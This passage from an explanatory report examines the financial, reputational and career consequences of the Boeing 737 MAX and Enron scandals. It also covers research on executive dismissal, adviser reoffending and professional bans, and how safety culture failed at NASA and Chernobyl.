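Boeing's insurance covered up to $2.5 billion of product liability, including up to $500 million for liability from a grounding, according to a presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019). Boeing recovered the full $500 million within months. Sheehan (2022), in *Boeing fleet suspension a historic loss for reinsurers*, reported that analysts estimated the whole claim at about $3 billion. Of that, about $2.25 billion was for the Ethiopian crash, up from an earlier estimate of $990 million.

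Insurers expected the Lion Air crash to cost them only about $330 million, according to The Insurance Insider's *Boeing claims report pegs Lion Air crash liability reserve at $330mn*. That is about $1.7 million for each person killed, compared with about $14 million in the Ethiopian crash. The figures are estimates from different years, so the gap may be smaller. The same faulty software caused both crashes, but the families of those killed in Ethiopia sued after much more about Boeing's conduct had become public, and they secured the right to American damages. Compensation is therefore an unreliable measure of harm, and a company that sells abroad may expect to pay less for some deaths than for others.

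Insurance weakens deterrence because the company does not bear the whole loss, although insurers can respond by raising premiums or refusing to cover crimes. Boeing could not pass its criminal penalties on to insurers because both settlements prohibit it from seeking reimbursement for them. The settlements also prohibit it from seeking a tax deduction for the penalties.

Boeing's admission of fraud could also prove expensive. In February 2026 Boeing began arbitration to recover more than $1 billion under Ethiopian Airlines' liability policy. In their court petition, which appears in Transnational Dispute Management's *Ethiopian Insurance Corporation v Boeing Company* (2026), the insurers contend that the policy does not cover Boeing's liability. They contend that even if it did, its exclusion for criminal activities would defeat the claim, because Boeing admitted defrauding the FAA. If they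 win on that ground, the admission will have cost Boeing about twice as much as its two criminal penalties combined.

### Who compensated Enron's investors

Three banks provided more than 90% of the $7.2 billion that Enron's investors recovered in their main class action. The Canadian bank CIBC paid $2.4 billion, JPMorgan Chase paid $2.2 billion and Citigroup paid $2 billion. The investors accused them of helping Enron disguise its debts, and the banks settled without admitting wrongdoing. Andersen contributed $72.5 million. The $7.2 billion was about a tenth of the estimated $74 billion in losses from Enron's collapse.

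The banks that refused to settle did better. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit ruled that investors could not sue Merrill Lynch, Credit Suisse and Barclays as a class, because in its view the banks had at most helped Enron deceive investors and had not deceived investors themselves. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Barclays, which had lent Chewco the money that was supposed to be outside equity, therefore paid nothing into the settlement, while CIBC paid billions. A bank could reasonably conclude from this that it should fight such suits longer.

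Enron's outside directors settled for $168 million. Insurance covered $155 million, and ten directors who had sold Enron shares paid the remaining $13 million themselves. This was unusual, as the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. But the $13 million was only about 10% of what the ten had made by selling Enron shares. Even directors who were certain they would have to return a tenth of their profits would have had little financial reason to ask awkward questions.

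### Measuring lost reputation

A company that cheats may also lose customers, pay more to borrow or have to offer better terms to suppliers. Economists estimate this reputational penalty from share prices, which reflect what investors expect the company to earn. They calculate how much the shares would normally have moved on the day the news broke, given how the rest of the market moved, and attribute the difference between that and the actual movement to the news.

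Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to false accounting. Its shares fall by 9% while the market rises by 1%, so the news has cost it about 10%, or $1 billion. If correcting the accounts removes $250 million of value that never existed, and investors expect $150 million in fines and damages, the remaining $600 million is the reputational penalty.

That remainder includes anything else the economists did not subtract, such as the cost of repairing a product or the expectation of stricter regulation. If investors had heard rumours beforehand, the fall in the share price on the day understates the loss.

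Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method in 2008 to 585 companies that the SEC and the Justice Department had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. Fines and damages accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss, and lost reputation for $2.71, more than seven times as much.

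This suggests that deterrence of accounting fraud isn't necessarily weak just because fines are small. Losing trust destroyed Enron within weeks, because an energy trader depends on other companies believing that it will pay. But the shareholders bore that loss, and executives who had sold some of their shares earlier, as Skilling had, avoided part of it.

### When the victims are not customers

Reputation does much less to protect outsiders. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations by public companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell when the news broke, but by about as much as the companies later paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left little or no reputational penalty. People who live near a polluting factory usually do not buy from it, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

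John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same pattern in finance. Their 2017 study examined about 40 penalties that British regulators imposed between 2001 and 2011. The regulators normally disclosed nothing until they announced a penalty, so investors learned everything at once, which makes the share-price evidence easier to interpret than in most American cases. When a company had wronged its customers or investors, the reputational loss averaged almost nine times the fine. When the victims were outsiders, the shares did not fall and may even have risen slightly.

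The sample is small and consists of British financial firms, so the results may not apply to aircraft manufacturers. But the two studies suggest that fines matter most when a company harms people it does not do business with, because it then loses little besides the fine.

Boeing harmed both the passengers who died and the airlines. Only the airlines were Boeing's customers, and some say it deceived them too. The Polish airline LOT is suing Boeing for fraud over its losses from the grounding, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Keeps LOT’s 737 MAX Fraud Claims Alive*. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air have sued on similar grounds and in August 2026 were still seeking testimony from a former Boeing executive, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. Investors have also won permission to sue as a class over statements about the MAX's safety, according to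 Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*.

### What the crashes cost Boeing in the market

Investors treated the first crash as a brief setback. Boeing's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day of the Lion Air crash but reached a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash. After that crash, they fell by about 11% in two days of trading, reducing the company's market value by about $27 billion.

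No one can say how much of that $27 billion was lost reputation. The eventual cost of nearly $19 billion included compensation for airlines, higher production costs and, according to Boeing (2020), about $4 billion in extra costs from stopping and restarting the production line. Investors in March 2019 could not have known that the grounding would last 20 months, so subtracting the full $19 billion from the $27 billion would not isolate lost reputation.

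Boeing's orders suggest that most airlines were willing to keep buying its aircraft. It won orders for 30 MAX jets at the Dubai Air Show in November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded. In the last quarter of 2024, a year that began with the door-plug blowout, it took 204 net orders (new orders minus cancellations) but delivered only 57 aircraft, according to Boeing (2025). The orders included 100 of the largest MAX model, which the FAA had not yet certified. In 2025 Boeing won 1,173 net orders, compared with 889 for Airbus.

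In May 2026 President Trump announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, according to JBizNews' *Boeing Hit With $49.5 Million Jury Verdict in 737 MAX Crash Case* (2026). China had been among the first countries to ground the MAX, but the deal is weak evidence of renewed trust because governments negotiate such purchases partly for political reasons.

Boeing's deliveries recovered more slowly:

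| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36% |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

Boeing and Airbus delivered about the same number of aircraft in 2018, but over the next seven years Airbus delivered about 2,160 more. The crashes explain only part of the gap. Boeing also had manufacturing defects on its 787 and a long strike in 2024, and the pandemic reduced demand for both companies' aircraft.

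Airlines angry with Boeing have few alternatives. Boeing and Airbus make almost all large passenger jets, and Airbus has orders for its A320 family that will take years to fill. An airline that leaves Boeing must join that queue and retrain its pilots and mechanics. If Boeing had ten rivals, it would probably have lost many more orders.

Boeing therefore lost business mainly because aviation authorities grounded the MAX, and most airlines started taking the plane again when the authorities allowed it. Boeing's losses were large, but a rival deciding how much to spend on safety may learn more from them about the cost of a grounding than about the value of customers' trust.

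### The afterlife of two names

Even a notorious name can keep some value. In 2002, former Andersen partners founded a tax advisory firm, which later bought the rights to the Andersen name and adopted it in 2014. The firm listed on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2025 and raised about $176 million. It advises on tax and does not audit public companies, the business in which Andersen had lost its clients' trust. The Supreme Court's decision to overturn Andersen's conviction also helped.

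On 2 December 2024, the 23rd anniversary of Enron's bankruptcy, a website announced as a joke that the company had returned. Its new chief executive was Connor Gaydos, a co-creator of Birds Aren't Real, a spoof conspiracy theory that birds are government drones. Gaydos's associates had bought the Enron trademark for $275. In January 2025 Gaydos unveiled a nuclear reactor for the home called the Enron Egg, and the website's small print described the project as parody. The new Enron then launched a real cryptocurrency, which soon lost most of its value.

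## Dismissal and what the executives did afterwards

Skilling, Fastow and Causey all found work after prison, but none ran a large company again. Prosecutors never charged the Enron executives who did best after the bankruptcy. Boeing's chief executive during both crashes lost his job but kept about $62 million, and just over a year later he was running another listed company.

### Life after prison

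Skilling's next venture began while he was still in prison. In January 2018, his wife Rebecca Carter, another former Enron executive, formed a Texas company called Veld, according to Lewis (2026), in *Jeffrey Skilling*. Skilling left custody in February 2019 and was soon meeting former Enron colleagues and pitching to investors. Veld would use software to forecast how much oil and gas existing wells would produce, and run an online market for stakes in those wells. It planned to charge a fee for marketing the stakes, according to Malay Mail's *Ex-Enron CEO Skilling launching new digital marketplace for oil investors, say sources* (2020).

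By June 2021 Veld had a website and a chairman, Ron Hulme, who had led the oil and gas practice at McKinsey, the consultancy where Skilling once worked. Hart Energy reported that Skilling had raised tens of millions of dollars, citing an estimate by an unnamed person familiar with what he had told potential investors. Ed Hirs, an energy lecturer at the University of Houston, thought Skilling's reputation would neither help nor hurt the business, which would have to compete with established firms.

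Veld doesn't seem to have lasted. In June 2022 it transferred its patent application to a new Houston company, DV Analytics, and two months later withdrew its registration to do business in Texas. Someone may have developed the technology further under another name, but Lewis concludes that Veld apparently did not give Skilling the comeback he may have wanted.

Lewis also points out that the patent application proposed putting stakes in wells into special purpose entities, which Enron had used to hide debt. This gives investors a reason to read the documents carefully, but it is not evidence of a second offence, since companies routinely use such entities legally and nobody appears to have accused Veld of fraud.

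A court had banned Skilling for life from serving as a director or senior executive of any public company, according to the SEC. Audit Analytics' *Enron Saga Concludes* dates the judgment to 8 December 2015, more than nine years after his conviction. The ban did not stop him from working on Veld, because it was a private company.

Fastow accepted a similar lifetime ban in 2004 and gave up more than $23 million. After prison he worked as a document-review clerk at a Houston law firm that had represented him, then became a speaker. In 2021 an agency listed his fee as $10,001 to $20,000 a speech, according to NBC Boston. He also speaks unpaid to students and fraud investigators. He often holds up his prison identity card together with a "CFO of the Year" trophy. In 2020 he described himself as "probably the person most responsible for Enron's failure" (Chediak, Farrell and Malik, 2021, *Enron's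 Cast of Characters*).

Fastow also works with KeenCorp, a Dutch company whose software looks for signs of tension in the language of employees' emails. The law professor Frank Partnoy wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that KeenCorp had tried the software on Enron's emails, which regulators had made public. The results suggested unusual tension on 28 June 1999, which the developers could not explain. Fastow recognized the date as the day Enron's board approved LJM1, the first partnership he ran openly. The story helps promote the software, but it is weak evidence that the software can detect fraud. Over several years of emails, some days will look tense by chance, and a company using the software would need to know how many false alarms it raises for each real problem.

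Causey, the former chief accounting officer, runs a small financial consultancy in Houston. Lay died six weeks after his conviction. Timothy Despain, a former assistant treasurer, received a lifetime ban on serving as an officer or director, and the SEC waived his fine because he couldn't pay it, according to Electricity Forum's *Former Enron executive settles SEC fraud charges*.

### The executives whom prosecutors did not charge

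Lou Pai ran Enron's retail energy business before David Delainey. He left about six months before the bankruptcy, having made more than $265 million by exercising options and selling shares. Prosecutors never charged him with a crime. In July 2008 the SEC accused him of illegally selling hundreds of thousands of Enron shares in May and June 2001 using nonpublic information (SEC, 2008). According to Chediak and colleagues, his lawyer argued that he sold because of his divorce.

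Pai settled without admitting or denying the accusation. He agreed to pay $31.5 million, about 12% of what he had made from his Enron shares, although the SEC's case covered only part of his sales. He also accepted a five-year ban, ending in 2013, on serving as an officer or director of a public company. He co-founded Element Markets, a carbon-trading firm in Houston, and was reportedly among those interested in investing in Veld.

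John Arnold was Enron's most successful natural gas trader, and the company paid him an $8 million bonus shortly before it went bankrupt. Neither prosecutors nor the SEC accused him of taking part in the accounting fraud. Prosecutors charged some Enron traders for manipulating California's electricity market, but they did not charge Arnold. In 2002 he founded a hedge fund, Centaurus, which made him a billionaire. He closed it in 2012 to concentrate on philanthropy, and he joined Meta's board in 2024.

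Greg Whalley had run Enron's trading business and became the company's president in August 2001, after Skilling resigned. Prosecutors did not charge him either. He moved to the Swiss bank UBS when it took over Enron's trading operation, and later worked at Arnold's fund.

Two other senior executives had left before the collapse. Richard Kinder resigned as president in 1996, when it became clear he would not be chief executive. He and a partner bought a pipeline company from Enron and built it into Kinder Morgan, one of the largest energy infrastructure companies in the world. In 2021 he was worth $7.8 billion. Rebecca Mark, who ran Enron's international business and then its water company, resigned in 2000 after losing a power struggle with Skilling. The authorities never accused her of taking part in the fraud. She now invests in energy, water and farming projects.

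| Person | Highest post at Enron | Criminal case | SEC ban | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | Chairman and chief executive | Convicted, then vacated on his death | None | None |
| Skilling | Chief executive | Convicted | Lifetime | Veld, an energy start-up |
| Fastow | Chief financial officer | Pleaded guilty | Lifetime | Paid speaker; KeenCorp |
| Causey | Chief accounting officer | Pleaded guilty | Not known | Small consultancy |
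| Pai | Head of retail energy | None | Five years | Co-founder of a carbon-trading firm |
| Whalley | President | None | None | UBS, then a hedge fund |
| Arnold | Gas trader | None | None | Hedge fund founder, philanthropist |
| Kinder | President | None | None | Founder of Kinder Morgan |
| Mark | Head of international business | None | None | Private investor |

The claim that Enron's executives returned to prominence is therefore true of Kinder and Arnold, but not of anyone who went to prison, apart from notoriety on the lecture circuit.

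### Charges, rank and money

Among these nine people, those who avoided criminal charges tended to have better later careers, while rank made little difference. Whalley and Kinder, who like Skilling had each been president, did well afterwards. Arnold, who was junior to almost everyone else in the table, became far richer than most of them.

What the executives did afterwards depended on the work they had done at Enron as well as on whether they were charged. The people prosecutors left alone were mostly those whose work had little to do with the false accounts. Arnold's trading made real money, and he could do the same work at a fund of his own. Skilling and Fastow were known for financial structures that had turned out to be fraudulent, and nobody would have given them similar jobs even if a jury had acquitted them.

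The timing of departure mattered too. Kinder left before the years whose accounts Enron had to restate, and made his fortune in pipelines. Pai had already made his fortune when he left and did not need an employer, which suggests that money can protect a career about as well as a clean record.

Most of Enron's staff had neither advantage. Laid-off employees at first received only about $4,500 each in severance. EnergyCapital quoted Diana Peters, a former employee who was still working in information technology at 74 because, she said, "I lost everything in Enron".

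### The whistleblower's career

Sherron Watkins, who had neither committed fraud nor left early, was one of *Time* magazine's people of the year in 2002 for warning Lay about Enron's accounts. She became a speaker and corporate consultant but had little success with the consulting. "I've never been hired for two-way communication," she told NBC Boston, adding that she seems to make companies uncomfortable. She has taught at Texas State University and the University of North Carolina.

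Her career since Enron is similar to Fastow's. Both give speeches about the fraud, which he ran and she reported. Hearing either of them speak poses little risk to a company, whereas a consultant might find problems in its accounts.

Many people fail as consultants for ordinary reasons, so her career alone can't prove that companies avoid whistleblowers. But it would not encourage an employee at another company who is deciding whether to speak up. If whistleblowers become famous but can't find steady work, the reward for reporting a fraud may not match the risk.

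### Boeing's departures

Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019 and dismissed him as chief executive that December. He received no severance pay and no bonus for the year, and he forfeited share awards worth $14.6 million. He kept about $62 million in pension benefits and shares that he was already entitled to. The forfeited awards were about a fifth of the combined total.

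In February 2021 Muilenburg's new company, New Vista, raised about $276 million on the stock market. New Vista was a special purpose acquisition company, a shell that raises money from the public and then looks for a private business to buy. Muilenburg planned to buy one in aerospace but found no suitable deal, and New Vista returned the money to its investors in early 2023.

The SEC fined Muilenburg in September 2022, while he was still running New Vista, but did not ban him from running public companies. It can seek a ban only for securities fraud that involves intent or recklessness, and it had accused him of negligence. Muilenburg, who led Boeing during two fatal crashes, can therefore still be an officer of a public company, although Despain, an assistant treasurer at Enron, is permanently barred. Because the law focuses on dishonesty, these bans do nothing about executives who are careless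 with safety.

Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had been a Boeing director since 2009, so he was on the board when Boeing launched the MAX, when the FAA certified it, and when Boeing kept it flying after the first crash. The directors offered him a $7 million award for meeting several goals, including the safe return of the MAX to service. They later refused to pay it because another goal, delivering the new 777X, was running years late.

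In March 2024, less than three months after the door-plug blowout, Boeing announced that Calhoun would leave by the end of the year. It valued his pay for 2023 at $32.8 million, 45% more than the year before, although he had declined a bonus of about $2.8 million because of the blowout. Kelly Ortberg, who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, replaced him in August 2024. Boeing described Calhoun's departure as a retirement and kept him as an adviser until March 2025.

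Several other executives left as well:

- Kevin McAllister, the head of commercial aircraft, lost his job in October 2019, after less than three years at Boeing.
- Ed Clark, the head of the MAX programme, left in February 2024. He had taken the job in 2021, after the crashes.
- Stan Deal, McAllister's successor, left on the day Boeing announced Calhoun's departure. Larry Kellner, the chairman, announced at the same time that he would not stand for re-election.

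Most of these people lost their jobs because of the posts they held when something went wrong. James McNerney, the chief executive who launched the MAX in 2011, had retired with his pension before it entered service. McAllister joined Boeing in November 2016, after the company had redesigned MCAS. The board may still have been right to replace the people it dismissed, since a new leader can change a company even if the old one did nothing wrong. But dismissal deters a bad decision only if the person making it expects to still be in the job when the consequences appear, and an aircraft takes longer to develop than many executives spend in one post.

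Mark Forkner's career suffered more than his superiors' in one respect. He left Boeing in 2018 to fly for Southwest Airlines, but was no longer working there by the time prosecutors charged him. He was acquitted more than two years after his messages had made him the best-known employee on the MAX programme.

### How often managers lose their jobs

In 2008, Karpoff, Lee and Martin published the largest study of what usually happens to managers after a scandal. They followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 cases of false accounting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement action, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been explicitly fired. Prosecutors charged 28% of the 2,206 with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

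The 93% figure overstates the effect of getting caught, because enforcement takes years and some managers would have left in that time anyway. If 12% of executives leave in an ordinary year, for example, about 54% will have gone after six years without any scandal. The remaining gap of about 40 percentage points would still be large. The study also found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more, which suggests that boards were responding to the misconduct.

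In a 2006 study, Hemang Desai, Chris Hogan and Michael Wilkins compared 146 companies that announced corrections to their accounts in 1997 or 1998 with companies of similar size in the same industries. Within two years, 60% of the companies that corrected their accounts had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of the others. Managers who left after a correction also had more trouble finding comparable jobs. Many corrections involve no fraud, so the study suggests that even a suspicion of bad accounting can damage a career.

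The outcome is different when regulators don't name anyone. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana studied senior bankers who had packaged American home loans into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of these securities came with false information about the loans. Their 2019 study found that these bankers were about as likely to keep their jobs, win promotion or find work elsewhere as similar colleagues in other parts of the same banks. This was true even of those who had signed the deals with the most misreporting. Banks paid billions of dollars to settle cases over these securities, but prosecutors charged very few people.

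Together these studies support the pattern at Enron. Managers whom the authorities name usually lose their jobs, while managers who took part in bad deals without being named may lose nothing. The study of the bankers suggests that they kept their jobs because their superiors had implicitly approved their actions. Firing people for following the company's own strategy would raise questions about who set it.

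Some of the cost also falls on people who did nothing wrong. Boris Groysberg and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2016 that executives who had once worked at a company with a scandal earned nearly 4% less in later jobs than their peers, even if they had left before the misconduct. Because this penalty doesn't depend on behaviour, it cannot deter misconduct, although it may give honest managers a reason to leave a company they distrust.

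### What dismissal costs

Losing a job costs some managers far more than others. Suppose two managers each earn $500,000 a year and could earn only $200,000 after a scandal. One is 45 and plans to work another 20 years, so dismissal would cost $6 million in lost pay. The other is 62 and plans to retire in three years, so dismissal would cost $900,000. If both see a one-in-three chance of discovery, the younger manager expects to lose $2 million and the older one $300,000. A $1 million bonus would tempt only the older manager.

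By the same calculation, dismissal is a weak threat to a chief executive who is already rich. Top executives at large companies are often near the end of their careers, and hold pensions and shares that the company cannot easily take back. The threat is stronger for the accountants, engineers and middle managers whose help a fraud requires, as long as they believe that discovery is likely. Dismissal would cost top executives more if the company held back pay for several years and could cancel it.

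### Advisers who offend again

Researchers know little about repeat offending by top executives, because there are so few of them. They know much more about financial advisers in the United States, whose disciplinary records are public. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the records of about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted events such as settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties, and dismissals after allegations of misconduct.

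About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct then lost their jobs, and 44% of the people who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. So out of every 100 offenders, about 50 stayed at their firms, 22 found a new firm, and 28 were out of the industry a year later. Those who moved usually took a pay cut and joined firms that already had more offenders on staff.

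Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About 0.6% of all advisers offend in a given year, so the rate for earlier offenders is about 3%. If that rate stays constant, about 26% of them will offend again within ten years. The true figure may be higher because some misconduct goes undetected.

Skilling, Fastow and Causey do not appear to have faced new charges since prison. If each had a 26% chance of offending again, there would be about a 40% chance that none of them would, so their clean records can't show that prison reformed them. The 26% figure is also only a rough guide, because none of the three went back to a job like the one in which he had offended.

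Barry Minkow did offend again. As a young man he ran ZZZZ Best, a carpet-cleaning company that invented most of its business, and he went to prison for fraud in the late 1980s. He later became a pastor and a well-known investigator of other people's frauds. He pleaded guilty in 2011 to a scheme to drive down the share price of the housebuilder Lennar with false accusations, and in 2014 to defrauding members of his own church. Minkow is an extreme case, and it would be unfair to judge Fastow by it, but it shows that someone can give a convincing public account of past wrongdoing without having reformed.

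Rehiring offenders may also spread misconduct to their new colleagues. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when their new colleagues had a record of it. The researchers estimated that each case leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues.

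In 2021, Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to erase complaints from their public records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the erased complaints had apparently contained useful warnings, even though the process exists to remove false ones.

### Rehabilitation and bans

The same figures can be used to argue for letting offenders work again. At a rate of 3% a year, banning 100 advisers with a record would prevent about three offences in the next year, or nearly five if Dimmock and his colleagues are right about the effect on coworkers. It would also put 97 people out of work who would have had no new known offence that year.

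Exclusion can also make crime more attractive. In Becker's model, people compare what an offence would bring with what they could earn honestly. If the offence would bring 10 and an honest job 6, the offence is worth 4 more. If a ban on all business work cuts honest earnings to 2, the difference rises to 8. Someone who has already lost a career also has less to lose by getting caught. Exclusion is also arguably unfair, since a person who has served a sentence has already received the punishment the court thought right.

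The case for a ban is stronger when the job gives someone the means to offend. A chief financial officer can mislead thousands of investors, while a consultant or lecturer cannot. Barring Fastow from running a public company's finances rules out one kind of job for him and does almost no harm to the public. Clients are also poor at protecting themselves. Egan and his colleagues found that misconduct was more common among financial advisers in areas with many older or less educated residents, even though anyone can look up an adviser's record for free.

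These arguments are compatible if a ban is narrow. Before barring an officer or director, American courts already weigh factors such as how serious the offence was, whether the person has offended before, how much they gained and how likely they are to reoffend. Congress made bans easier to obtain in 2002 by lowering the legal test from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". The SEC obtained 124 bans in its 2024 fiscal year.

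The SEC can also suspend a professional's right to practise before it. It accused two of Enron's lawyers, Jordan Mintz and Rex Rogers, of failing to disclose millions of dollars that Fastow had received through the LJM partnerships. According to the SEC's *Jordan H. Mintz and Rex R. Rogers*, the agency suspended both under the rule that governs this right. A lawyer under such a suspension can still do other legal work.

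The main weakness of American bans is that they cover only public companies. In Britain, a court can disqualify someone for up to 15 years from directing or managing any limited company, including a private one. Under that rule, Skilling would have needed a court's permission to help manage a company like Veld. The American approach is based on the assumption that private investors can look after themselves. That is reasonable for the professional oil and gas investors Skilling was courting, who would all have recognized his name, but less so for small suppliers who lend to a private company or employees who have never heard of its founder.

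## Safety culture and what changed inside Boeing

Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight people give safety against cost and schedule. Boeing has replaced its chief executive twice since the MAX crashes, but each new leader inherited the same factories and many of the same habits. After the crashes, Boeing also reorganized its engineers and gave employees a new way to report problems, but four years later someone in its 737 factory closed a door plug without the four bolts that hold it in place.

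### From Chernobyl to Boeing

The term "safety culture" spread after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term that year in a report that mostly blamed the station's operators. In 1991 the group defined a safety culture as one that treats nuclear safety as "an overriding priority".

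In 1992 the group revised its account of the accident. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly sped up the reaction. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another power station in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Like the MAX pilots, they did not know about a dangerous feature of the machine they were controlling. The group now criticized the safety culture of the reactor's designers and regulators as well.

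Researchers disagree about what a culture consists of, and so about how to change it. The psychologist Edgar Schein described culture as a set of assumptions that a group shares and teaches to its new members, and he thought leaders did more than anyone else to shape it. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about several industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that an organization's structure creates its culture. People's habits depend on whom they report to, who can overrule them and what earns them a bonus. If an engineer's pay depends on a manager who has to meet a delivery date, a speech about safety will not change much. Hopkins recommends that safety specialists report to the top of the company through their own line of management.

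The two views overlap, since Schein also thought that leaders teach people most through what they measure and reward. The psychologist James Reason, whose model of safety culture Boeing adopted, believed that a company could build such a culture through practical measures. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* quotes his warning that the "safety faith" people acquire after a bad accident is often short-lived.

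### Asking workers about safety

Researchers can't observe shared beliefs directly, so they measure what they call safety climate by asking employees how much priority safety gets at work. Dov Zohar published an early survey of this kind in 1980, covering 20 Israeli factories. On a typical questionnaire, workers score their managers from 1 to 5 on whether they respond quickly to reports of hazards or consider safety when they promote people. Researchers average each team's scores after checking that its members broadly agree, because an average of 3 would misrepresent a team in which half the members answered 1 and half answered 5.

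In 2009, Michael Christian and three colleagues combined the results of 90 studies. The correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was only −0.14 for an individual worker's opinion of the climate.

Suppose 50 teams have a good climate and 50 have a poor one, and half of the 100 teams have a high injury rate. A correlation of −0.39 means about 35 of the poor-climate teams have a high injury rate, compared with 15 of the good-climate teams. With a correlation of −0.14, the numbers are about 29 and 21. A survey can therefore help a company decide which teams to look at first, but it will often be wrong about a particular team.

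Injuries may also worsen a workplace's safety climate, because workers who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that managers don't care about safety. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and three colleagues tested the two directions separately. The correlation was −0.24 between climate and later injuries, and −0.29 between injuries and later climate. Some questionnaires exaggerated the relationship by including questions that were not really about climate. Managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than anything else the surveys asked about.

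A 2019 analysis by Lixin Jiang, Lindsey Lavaysse and Tahira Probst covered 120 samples and more than 80,000 workers. Questionnaires written for a particular industry predicted workers' behaviour better than general ones, but were no better at predicting accidents and injuries.

These studies mostly concern injuries to workers, which are weak evidence of whether an aircraft is safe. BP had relied on its low injury rate as a sign of safety before the Texas refinery explosion in 2005. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to a worker. Most of the 737 factory workers interviewed for the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the blowout, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), also took "safety culture" to mean health and safety at work.

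### How NASA got used to a fault

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them.

On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned part of a ring. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated. Tests showed that a ring could lose nearly twice as much material and still seal the joint, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. The engineers decided that the damage was an acceptable risk.

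That decision changed what the engineers considered normal. When gas damaged more rings in 1984, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. Then soot got past the first of two rings, and they reasoned that the second would hold. In April 1985 a first ring failed completely and gas damaged the second. In response, NASA formally restricted launches, but its booster manager waived the restriction for every later flight.

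Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers had shown O-ring damage on both cold and warm flights, which made temperature seem unimportant, but they had left out the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

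The shuttle's earlier successful flights were also weak evidence that it was safe. The Challenger disaster happened on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 79%. Even at a risk of 4%, it would have been 38%.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision seemed a small and reasonable step from the last. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. But Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had not accepted the fault as normal, and six months before the accident he warned his superiors in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

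### Why Columbia repeated the pattern

A presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident in public, and NASA redesigned the joint. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing.

NASA's design rules required that nothing hit the shuttle during launch, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a booster, and NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but managers did not get them because nobody could show that it was.

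The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan advised, found that NASA had repaired the joint without removing the conditions that had led people to accept the fault. NASA had created a new safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they checked. The shuttle budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Managers faced a deadline for work on the space station, and NASA had given them a screensaver that counted down to it, like the clock in the MAX managers' conference room.

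This history supports Hopkins's view. The commission had told everyone at NASA what went wrong with Challenger, but 17 years later the agency still had similar reporting lines and schedule pressure.

### Learning and forgetting

Organizations learn from disasters, at least for a while. In a 2009 study of American coal mines, Peter Madsen found that mines became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after those at other mines. In 2010, Madsen and Vinit Desai found that companies and agencies that launch rockets improved more after failures than after successes, and that they forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

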